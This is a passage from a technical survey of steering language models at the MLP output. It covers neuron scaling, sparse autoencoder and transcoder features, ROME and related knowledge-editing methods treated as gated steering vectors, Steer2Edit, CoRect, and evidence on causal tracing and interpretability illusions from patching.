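Here g_i estimates how much the target behaviour improves as neuron i becomes more active. Wu and colleagues calculate it from the model's responses by marking the words that express the behaviour, such as "not ethical" in a refusal, and taking gradients of their probability. F_i estimates how much scaling the neuron disturbs the model's predictions on continuations of Wikipedia text. The constant k sets the overall strength, and λ prevents extreme multipliers when F_i is close to zero. A neuron is therefore changed a lot only if it helps the target behaviour a lot relative to the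 disturbance it causes. The multipliers are built into the columns of W_d, so steering adds no computation when the model runs.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Capability is the average score on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. CAA is the residual-stream method of Rimsky and colleagues, and AurA is an earlier method that dampens neurons according to how well they detect toxic text.

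| Method | Toxic continuations | Capability | Successful harmful requests | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.2% | 74.5 | 15.5% | 74.5 |
| CAA (residual stream) | 19.5% | 75.0 | 14.0% | 65.1 |
| AurA | 10.8% | 73.0 | 0.0% | 13.9 |
| Equal scaling of selected neurons | 4.3% | 72.8 | 1.5% | 71.6 |
| CANS | 1.0% | 75.0 | 1.8% | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.5% | 73.9 | 8.0% | 74.1 |

AurA stopped every harmful request, but its capability score of 13.9 suggests that the model could do very little afterwards. Equal scaling used gradients to select neurons but ignored the side effects of changing them, and lost more capability than CANS. The comparison supports taking those side effects into account, but it is weak evidence that neurons are a better place to steer than the residual stream. CANS optimizes hundreds of thousands of multipliers across all layers and includes a term that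 protects capability, while CAA uses a difference of means without such a term. Wu and colleagues also compared the methods, each at the setting that most suppressed the unwanted behaviour, so the capability scores do not correspond to equally strong steering.

The results for false answers were less consistent. CANS reduced them from 17.8% to 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only from 32.5% to 29.8% in Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues included "I don't know" among the answers they promoted, so some of Llama's improvement may come from more cautious replies. They acknowledge that a few marked words are a poor guide to behaviours that depend on the model's knowledge as a whole.

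### Steering a sparse autoencoder feature

Instead of using the model's own neurons, one can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the MLP output and steer with its features. The SAE rewrites the output as

m = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b + e

where f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is the vector that the feature contributes, and b is a constant. The remainder e is the reconstruction error, the part of m that the SAE fails to reproduce.

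To change feature i's activation from f_i to f_i′, one adds (f_i′ − f_i)d_i to the MLP output, where d_i is the feature's direction. Unlike a single neuron's value vector, d_i can point in any direction, including one that the MLP produces only by combining many neurons. Always adding the same multiple of d_i is the same as using a fixed steering vector.

Replacing m with the edited reconstruction deletes the reconstruction error e at every token, which changes the layer's output even where no feature has been edited. In tests by Ye and colleagues, SAEs trained on the output of a middle-layer MLP explained 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B, so e can be large. Adding only the difference for one feature preserves e, but any trace of the concept in e also remains, so setting the feature to zero may not fully remove the concept. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder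 Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites evidence that much of this error is predictable from the original activation, which suggests that it is not merely noise.

### Transcoders

An SAE on the MLP output sees only the result of the MLP's computation. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and learns to predict its output, so it acts as a wider substitute for the MLP in which only a few units are active at a time:

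z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc determines what activates a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the vector the feature writes. They play the same roles as a neuron's key and value vectors. Steering uses the same formula as before, changing z_i and adding the resulting difference to the real MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer ones, whose features also help predict the outputs of all later MLPs. Steering a cross-layer feature therefore means adding a different vector at each of those layers.

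*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested SAEs and transcoders on a model designed so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known value vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the same MLP's output, and its learned vectors had about 53% higher cosine similarity to the true ones. Access to the MLP's input evidently helps, but the advantage may be smaller in ordinary models, which activate many more neurons at once.

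A substitute for an MLP may not preserve the model's behaviour even if its reconstruction error is low. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a simpler substitute than a transcoder by keeping only an MLP's most active neurons and passing their output through a trained linear map. It reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder but kept the model's next-word predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the model writes.

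### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs those transcoders imitate. In late layers, many features closely matched one neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they wrote. In the Gemma 3 models, these copies' share of late-layer feature activity rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion. Early layers had few such copies.

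Ye and colleagues found that 66% of the features in a Gemma-2-2B transcoder resembled no neuron and only 3% were nearly identical to one. This seems to conflict with the result above, but they counted features in a middle layer and used a stricter definition of a match. Features that copy a neuron are usually a minority, and they are active more than ten times as often as the others.

The features that copy neurons also appear to account for most of the computation. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder features that matched these neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The other features were less consistent between training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each, starting from different random weights, only about 22,000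 features in one had a close match in the other. A feature that doesn't reappear in a second training run may still be a usable steering vector, but it is poor evidence of how the model represents a concept.

Transcoders have an advantage over individual neurons for narrow concepts. To predict the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in layer 22 that also respond to unrelated things. Transcoder features, which combined two to four neurons each, responded more specifically to the colour. For 76% of the 1,500 two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase, while the best neuron almost never did.

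Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as consistent as transcoder features on the texts that activate them most, but less consistent at lower activations. Scaling a neuron by a multiplier affects all of its activations, so it also strengthens or weakens the neuron's responses to unrelated text.

### Features from the MLP and from the residual stream

Most steering with SAE features is done in the residual stream, where the choice of feature is crucial. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, which measures how well its top tokens match the text that activates it, and an output score, which measures how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were fairly ineffective even when they looked relevant. The study did not cover MLP features, but the same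 is probably true of them, since a neuron's key and value vectors can concern different things.

Choosing better features may also explain why results have improved. SAE features had done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using supervised data and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights.

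No one seems to have directly compared steering with features from MLP outputs to steering with features from the residual stream. The two should differ most when used to remove a concept, because setting an MLP feature to zero removes only one layer's contribution to that concept.

That contribution may be too small to matter. Ye and colleagues tried to change one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, by editing a single middle layer in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Edits through neurons, SAE features and transcoder features (available only for Gemma) each succeeded in at most about 1% of cases. Changing only one MLP would be expected to have little effect if many MLPs write information about the same entity, as studies of factual recall suggest.

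Cross-layer transcoders are meant to solve this by letting one feature write to many layers. In a preliminary study of two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that relied most on these cross-layer connections were the least similar to any neuron. They suspect that the connections do not reflect how the original model computes its output. Steering such a feature could still change the text, but perhaps not through the mechanism that normally produces the behaviour.

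## Knowledge editing as a steering vector that fires on one subject

Scaling a neuron changes how much of its value vector enters the MLP output, while knowledge editing changes the value vectors themselves. Knowledge editing aims to replace a single fact in a trained model, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, without changing anything else. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits the down-projection of one MLP. The edited MLP adds a fixed vector to its usual output, at full strength when the subject comes up and ideally not at all otherwise.

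### How ROME writes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used a localization test called causal tracing to choose a middle layer to edit. They call the MLP's whole hidden activation a key k and the MLP output Wk its value, where W is the down-projection. This key and value belong to the whole layer, unlike the key and value vectors of single neurons.

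The subject's key k* is the hidden activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over texts that each have a different random opening and end in the name. Averaging is necessary because the activation varies somewhat with context.

Next they looked for an MLP output v* that makes the model state the new fact. With all weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the output at the subject's last token until the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". A second loss term penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model treats the subject as. Replacing the original output Wk* with v* is the same as adding v* − Wk*, so this difference is a trained steering vector.

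The last step changes W by a matrix ΔW so that k* yields v* with no intervention at run time. Many matrices would do this, and ROME uses the one that disturbs other outputs least. Write d for v* − Wk*. The edit has to satisfy ΔW k* = d. On ordinary text, the average squared length of the disturbance ΔW k is

trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where C is the average of kkᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Minimizing this under the condition, with Lagrange multipliers, gives 2ΔW C = μk*ᵀ for some vector μ. Because C is symmetric, ΔW = ½μ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The condition ΔW k* = d then requires ½μ = d / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so

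ΔW = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is a rank-one edit. It adds a multiple of the same vector d to every neuron's value vector.

### The edit as a gated steering vector

For any key k, the edited layer outputs

(W + ΔW)k = Wk + g(k)(v* − Wk*), where g(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the same for every input and only the number g(k) varies, so the edit is a steering vector with strength α = g(k). We can call g(k) a gate, but it is unrelated to the gate projection of a gated MLP. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) also describes ROME's edit as hard-coding a steering vector.

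As an example, let W be the identity matrix, let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and let k* = (2, 1) and v* = (2, 3). The added vector is v* − Wk* = (2, 3) − (2, 1) = (0, 2). C⁻¹k* is (0.5, 1), and its dot product with k* is 2, so the gate for a key (a, b) is (0.5a + b)/2.

| Key | Output before | Gate | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 3) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 1) |
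| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) |

Without C, the gate would depend on the plain dot product with k*, and the last two keys would get gate values of 0.8 and 0.6. All three keys have a 2 in the first entry, but so does a lot of ordinary text, since the average square of that entry is 4. Dividing by C gives less weight to what is common, so the gate depends more on what is distinctive about the subject.

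The gate is a linear function of the key with no threshold, so the key (4, 2) gets twice the vector and (−2, −1) gets its opposite. The gate's average square over ordinary text is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which is 0.5 in the example. The edit is therefore more selective for a subject with an unusual key than for one whose key resembles most others.

The gate depends on the hidden activation, so an adapter at the block output could not generally compute the gate, though the vector itself could still be added at either site.

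In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model computes the key at "Needle" without using the words that follow, so the gate has the same value whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the height. Later attention layers have to pick out the new city when the prompt is about location and ignore it otherwise.

### ROME's results in 2022

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The benchmark repeats this test on paraphrases and checks neighbouring subjects whose old answer is still correct, such as other places in Seattle. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

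| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Each of the other methods either failed to generalize or damaged the neighbours. ROME did about as well on GPT-J, scoring 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

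These results show that one gated vector can change what a model writes about a subject across different wordings. They are weaker evidence that the model has learned the fact. After an edit giving Pierre Curie's field as medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that edited models generate plausible but made-up details like this.

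### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K are the subjects' keys and the columns of M are the outputs they should produce, the update to each layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives it, is

ΔW = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

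According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference in what the two methods optimize is that ROME requires the exact output for the new key, while MEMIT balances that goal against preserving the outputs for other keys. For a single fact, MEMIT adds the same vector as ROME, but the gate is multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the example s is 2, so the gate for k* is 2/3 and the output is about (2, 2.33) instead of (2, 3). With many facts, the layer adds a sum of steering vectors, each with its own gate.

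MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The smaller changes add up to the complete change by the output of the last layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that the method handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches.

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues (2025), protects existing knowledge by setting the gate to zero for a chosen set of keys. It projects the update onto directions in which those keys have no component, so the edit cannot change their outputs. Fang and colleagues report that the projection improved most existing methods of this type by an average of 36.7%.

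Suppose the protected keys in the example all point along (1, 0). The gate must then ignore a key's first entry, and it must equal the second entry to give 1 for k*. The key (2, 0) now gets 0 instead of 0.5, but (2, −1), which got 0 under ROME, gets −1. The guarantee covers only the protected directions, so an edit can become less selective elsewhere. Keys from ordinary text probably have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so in practice the method must treat directions where those components are very small as free.

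### The new answer turns up in the wrong places

The gate does not depend on the question, so an edit should affect every question about its subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2024) measured how often this happens. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the test questions include when Microsoft was founded, who founded Amazon, and which college the founder of Microsoft attended. "Steve Jobs" is the wrong answer to all three. The table gives the average probability GPT-J assigns to the new answer on such questions.

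| Question | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different relation | 0.6% | 37.5% | 54.2% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
| Different subject, same relation | 0.3% | 56.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Two-step question | 0.3% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 11.1% |

ROME's errors occur where the gate formula predicts. The edit hardly affects other subjects, but when the model is asked about a different fact concerning the edited subject, it still gives the new answer more than half the probability. Fine-tuning has no such gate and damages answers about both the edited subject and other subjects. The standard tests do not detect ROME's problem, since it scored 99.9% on the new fact and 99.3% on paraphrases in the same study.

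The problem comes mainly from how ROME trains v*. The objective rewards the new answer on one kind of question, and only the "is a" prompt discourages it on others. The easiest solution for gradient descent is probably a vector that promotes "Steve Jobs" in general rather than one that represents him as the founder. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), trains v* so that the edited model processes the question much as the original model does when the prompt already contains the new fact. This cut the error on other questions about the subject from 54% to 10%, while the paraphrase score fell only from 99.3% to 96.3%. Adding training examples about the subject's other properties also helped MEMIT, but adding paraphrases of the new fact made its overfitting worse.

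The same mistake is easy to make with any trained steering vector. If all the training prompts call for the desired words, the vector may just promote those words. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector for mathematical reasoning mostly made Qwen begin with "To". Training the vector in the residual stream instead would give the same result. The training set should include prompts where the steered behaviour would be wrong.

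### Related facts that stay the same

Edits also do not carry over to statements that follow from the new fact. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and Meng and colleagues note that altering both takes two edits. The gate explains this too, because the second sentence's subject is the iconic landmark in Seattle, which has a different key, so the gate for the first edit is probably almost closed when the model answers.

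Results on two-step questions are more mixed. In GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the correct new answer (such as the college that Steve Jobs attended) from 5.2% to 18.0%, so some of the consequences followed. But the probability of the edited answer rose even more. After the edit, the correct answer was more probable than the edited answer in only 35% of cases, down from 94% before.

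Translation is a clean test because it changes the words but not the fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and computed ROME's gate for the same subjects in other languages. The gate is 1 for the English key by construction. It averaged 0.21 in German, 0.09 in Chinese, 0.03 in Hindi and 0.02 in Urdu, so in Urdu the layer adds about 2% of the vector.

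They then trained the model to give the same subject similar hidden activations across languages, which raised the gate to 0.86 in German and to between 0.52 and 0.62 in the others. Success rates rose by 13 points in Urdu and 6 in Chinese, barely changed in Hindi and fell by 11 in German. The likely reason is that each language needs a different vector, so raising the gate adds more of an English vector that points largely in the wrong direction. When Verma and colleagues edited the German version of a fact directly, the part of the German vector perpendicular to the English one was 0.91 times as long as the English vector.

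An ordinary steering vector is always on, so it cannot fail to fire as a knowledge edit can, but its direction may still be wrong for some text. For example, a vector computed from English examples of a behaviour may have little effect on Urdu text even at full strength, and increasing α would not correct its direction.

### Damage from many edits

Each edit adds another matrix to W. If the edits have similar sizes and unrelated directions, the total change grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 edits change the weights 100 times as much as one. If they share a direction, it grows in proportion to their number. The gates also aren't exactly zero on unrelated text. If each gate is typically 0.02 there, a single edit adds 2% of its vector, which should be harmless. But after 2,500 edits with unrelated vectors, these additions sum to a vector as long as one complete edit (0.02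 × √2,500 = 1), and the layer adds it on nearly every token.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli observed this kind of decline in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). They used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one after another. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell continuously, as it had with ROME. ROME wrote every new fact until the model collapsed. MEMIT wrote new facts less reliably, but the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits and was more robust to single edits that can disable a model. This is roughly what one would expect from smaller gates and a change divided among several layers.

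Even one edit can be large compared with the rest of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split edited down-projections into rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was typically almost the same as the ROME edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and removing it restored the original answer in 87% of cases. The edits stood out less in Llama 3 8B, where the similarity was 0.20 and restoring 80% of the answers required removing 15 pieces.

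Youssef and colleagues also trained models to name the new answer from the edited weights alone. They succeeded in 99% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 96% for Llama 3 8B. Someone with access to the weights may therefore be able to find and remove a steering vector stored there with a rank-one edit.

Users can switch off one run-time steering vector before using another, so the effects do not accumulate in this way. Several vectors used at once would still interfere with each other. Verma and colleagues measured this kind of interference for batches of MEMIT edits. When they made edits in English and tested them in German, the gates that opened for the wrong facts had four to five times the combined strength of the gates for the right facts. In Hindi and Urdu, they had 8 to 20 times the strength.

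### Weaker results on a newer model

The nearly perfect scores from 2022 do not always hold on other models. In Verma and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, only 51% of ROME's English edits succeeded on CounterFact, compared with 97% for AlphaEdit and 5% for MEMIT. On zsRE, a second set of questions, ROME and AlphaEdit each scored 76% and MEMIT scored 27%.

These results don't establish the limits of the methods. The study applied MEMIT and AlphaEdit to layers 16 to 20 and ROME to layer 20, and it focused on transfer between languages, so other settings might do better in English. The score also looks unreliable. ROME's English edits scored 73% when tested in German, higher than in English, although the German gate was only 0.21. This is probably because the model already preferred the "new" answer for many of the German prompts.

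A layer and method that worked on GPT-J can fail on a current model. Steering at the MLP output depends on the same kinds of choices, so a layer or strength taken from an older paper needs to be tested again. It is also worth testing whether the model generates the desired answer, since CounterFact only measures whether one answer has become more likely than another.

### Steer2Edit turns steering vectors into weight edits

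If an edit is a gated steering vector, one can also make an edit by starting from a steering vector and building a gate for it. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for behaviours instead of facts. It computes a separate difference of means at every attention output and MLP output. It then makes a rank-one edit to each attention head and MLP neuron, in proportion to how strongly that component already writes along or against the steering vector.

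For each neuron, the method takes the cosine similarity between the layer's steering vector and the neuron's average contribution to the MLP output. If the similarity's absolute value is below a threshold t, the method ignores it. Otherwise, it subtracts t from the absolute value and divides by a constant to get the edit size. With t = 0.2 and a constant of 0.3, similarities of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 give edit sizes of 2, 1 and 0. The method strengthens the first neuron's effect because it promotes the behaviour, and weakens the second's because it works against the behaviour.

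Both changes come to the same thing. If the neurons' average activations are positive, each edit adds a positive multiple of the steering vector to the neuron's value vector. Write v for the steering vector scaled to length 1, and a_1 and a_2 for the activations of the first two neurons. The edited MLP then adds

(2a_1 + a_2)v

to its output. This has the same form as ROME, with one fixed vector and a gate that is linear in the hidden activation. ROME's gate responds to a subject, while this one opens when the neurons most involved in the behaviour are active.

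Sun and colleagues tested whether edited models refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and whether they prefer true answers to false ones. They also adapted AlphaEdit to the same tasks. They measured capability as average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions.

| Method | Refusals, Llama-2-7B | Capability | Truthful answers, Llama-3-8B | Capability |
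|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% | 53.1% | 62.7% |

The large gain in refusals lowered Llama-2's capability score by about a fifth. But Sun and colleagues report that, at equal capability, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method they tried by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening step-by-step reasoning. They also checked whether Llama-2 had just become more reluctant in general, using harmless requests that look suspicious. The unedited model refused 60% of these. When Steer2Edit and ordinary steering both raised that to about 66%, the edited model refused 28 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the steered one.

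Part of Steer2Edit's advantage may come from its three tuned settings and its ability to change components in every layer, while two of the three steering methods act on the residual stream at a single layer. The ablations are better evidence that the gate matters. When Sun and colleagues made the edits respond to the average input instead of the relevant one, Llama-3's capability fell from 62.7% to 25.3% and its truthfulness fell slightly. Gemma-2-2B showed no such loss. This test mostly concerns attention heads, because each neuron has only one input.

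AlphaEdit may have failed because it edited one MLP layer, or because it closed the gate on all directions that harmless prompts use. Harmful prompts probably produce keys in much the same directions, which would keep the gate mostly closed for them too. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to overly restrictive protection, but the experiment does not separate this from the effect of editing a single layer.

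For choosing a site, the most useful experiments edited only one type of component at a time. Refusals and truthfulness responded mainly to edits of attention heads. Editing only MLP neurons gave smaller gains and, for refusals, reduced capability earlier. Reasoning length depended on many small MLP edits across many layers, and attention edits did little. The MLP output may therefore be the wrong place to make a model refuse more, but a reasonable place to shorten its reasoning. These results come from gated edits in two models per behaviour, and vectors that are always on could behave differently.

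### CoRect removes what MLPs write against the evidence

CoRect applies the steering view of editing at run time. Ma and colleagues studied models that are given a document in the prompt but contradict it from memory. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary in 500 such cases. In 282 of them, the correct answer was the top token at some layer but not in the final prediction, and in 128 of those 282, the model lost it only at the last layer. They suspected that late MLPs were overwriting information from the document with stored facts.

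ROME could not fix this, because it needs to know the right answer in advance. CoRect guesses the next token instead. It runs the model with and without the full prompt, finds the tokens that the prompt makes more likely, and favours those that the model attends to in the document. Let w be the chosen token's row in the output matrix. Wherever an MLP output m has a negative component along w, CoRect removes that component:

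m − (m · w / |w|²) w

For example, if w = (0, 1), an MLP output of (3, −2) becomes (3, 0), while (3, 2) stays the same.

This is conditional directional ablation, and here the site matters. At the block output, the token's total score might be positive even though the latest MLP lowered it, and the rule would then do nothing. Applying the rule to each MLP output separately finds the layers that lower the token's score and leaves earlier contributions in place.

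The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on six question-answering benchmarks. The middle column gives the best of three methods that only adjust the final word probabilities.

| Model | Normal decoding | Best output-level method | CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.1 | 50.8 | 53.5 |

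Removing exactly the negative component worked best on the benchmark where Ma and colleagues varied the strength of the correction. Doubling the correction, which makes the MLP promote the token, did worse. CoRect also beat outputting the guessed token directly, which was sometimes a misspelled fragment such as "Ciff" for "Cliff". CoRect requires extra computation for every token.

Ma and colleagues did not try the same correction on attention outputs or the full stream, so the gains do not show that the MLP output is the best site for it. In explaining why ROME works, they prove that the edit adds v* − Wk*, but they also claim without proof that this vector points roughly along the new answer's row in the output matrix. That would make sense if ROME added the vector where the model predicts the answer. But ROME adds it at the subject, usually several tokens earlier, so the vector has to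 be in a form that later attention heads can use, which need not resemble the answer's output direction.

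## Why a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues had evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts, and they took successful ROME edits to those layers as confirmation. Later experiments showed that edits work just as well in layers where the same kind of evidence shows little sign of the fact. A ROME edit is a gated steering vector, so the same doubt applies to conclusions drawn from steering.

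### Causal tracing

The original evidence came from causal tracing, which measures how far one activation can restore a fact that the model has lost. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
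3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that activation.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so restoration could recover about 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. That vector contains everything written at the token up to that layer, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the same token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6.

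In a further test, they restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The MLPs between those layers therefore seem necessary for turning early information about the subject into the answer. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values did not have a similar effect.

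This is fairly good evidence that the middle MLPs matter as a group. It is much weaker evidence that any single one does, because the 6.6 points come from restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at once. Restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect. ROME still edits only one layer. Meng and colleagues justified this by conjecturing that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

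They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the subject's last token in layer 18, close to layer 17, where the tracing effect for MLPs peaked. However, both peaks are averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, a fact whose tracing effect peaks in an unusual layer should be easier to edit there.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

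Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this separately for each fact. They traced 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J predicted correctly, restoring the outputs of five MLP layers at a time. For many facts, restoration had the largest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

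ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), but in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in ROME's scores each factor explains.

| Factor | New answer on the edited prompt | New answer on paraphrases |
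|---|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

The first column may make tracing look worse than it is. Nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, so tracing had little variation to explain. The last layer is a special case because no attention layer follows it to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. Scores on paraphrases varied much more, but tracing still added only 2.4 points to what the choice of layer explained.

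Hase and colleagues looked for cases in which tracing would help. They tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they tried erasing or strengthening the old fact instead of replacing it. They also trained the model to give the right answer when the subject was corrupted, which closely matches what causal tracing does. Across these combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 points for the edited prompt. It added 0.2 points for ROME on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the tracing results to choose one.

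Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers write. This is plausible if we view ROME as a gated steering vector. The edit needs a hidden activation that identifies the subject and later attention layers that can use the added vector. Most layers meet both conditions, whether or not they held the old fact. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the unmodified model carries the information, but that is a different question from where a new vector can change the answer.

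### Directions that work only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can succeed inside an MLP that plays no part in the task. They studied patching along one direction, which replaces only part of an activation with its value from another run. If a is the current hidden activation, a′ is the one from the other run and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

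a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

The patch can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and the model responds to changes along v. But v can combine two unrelated directions that each supply one of these properties.

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input. An input of x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is the third neuron plus twice the second. Only the third neuron passes the input to the output. The first also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing the second would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero.

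Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in the first neuron to switch on the second, which the network never does by itself, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the first two neurons normally carry the input to the output.

Many dimensions of an MLP's hidden activation have no effect on the MLP output. In the smallest GPT-2, the down-projection W_d turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so there are at least 2,304 such dimensions. They form the kernel of W_d, the set of vectors that it maps to zero. The part of a hidden activation in the kernel can differ between two prompts without changing the output, like the activation of the first neuron in the example.

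### The test on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the smallest GPT-2, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups and had seemed to contribute little.

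The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has a desired effect. They trained one direction in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, each to make the model answer as if the names had come in the opposite order. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

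| What they patched | Hidden activation of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its no-effect part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

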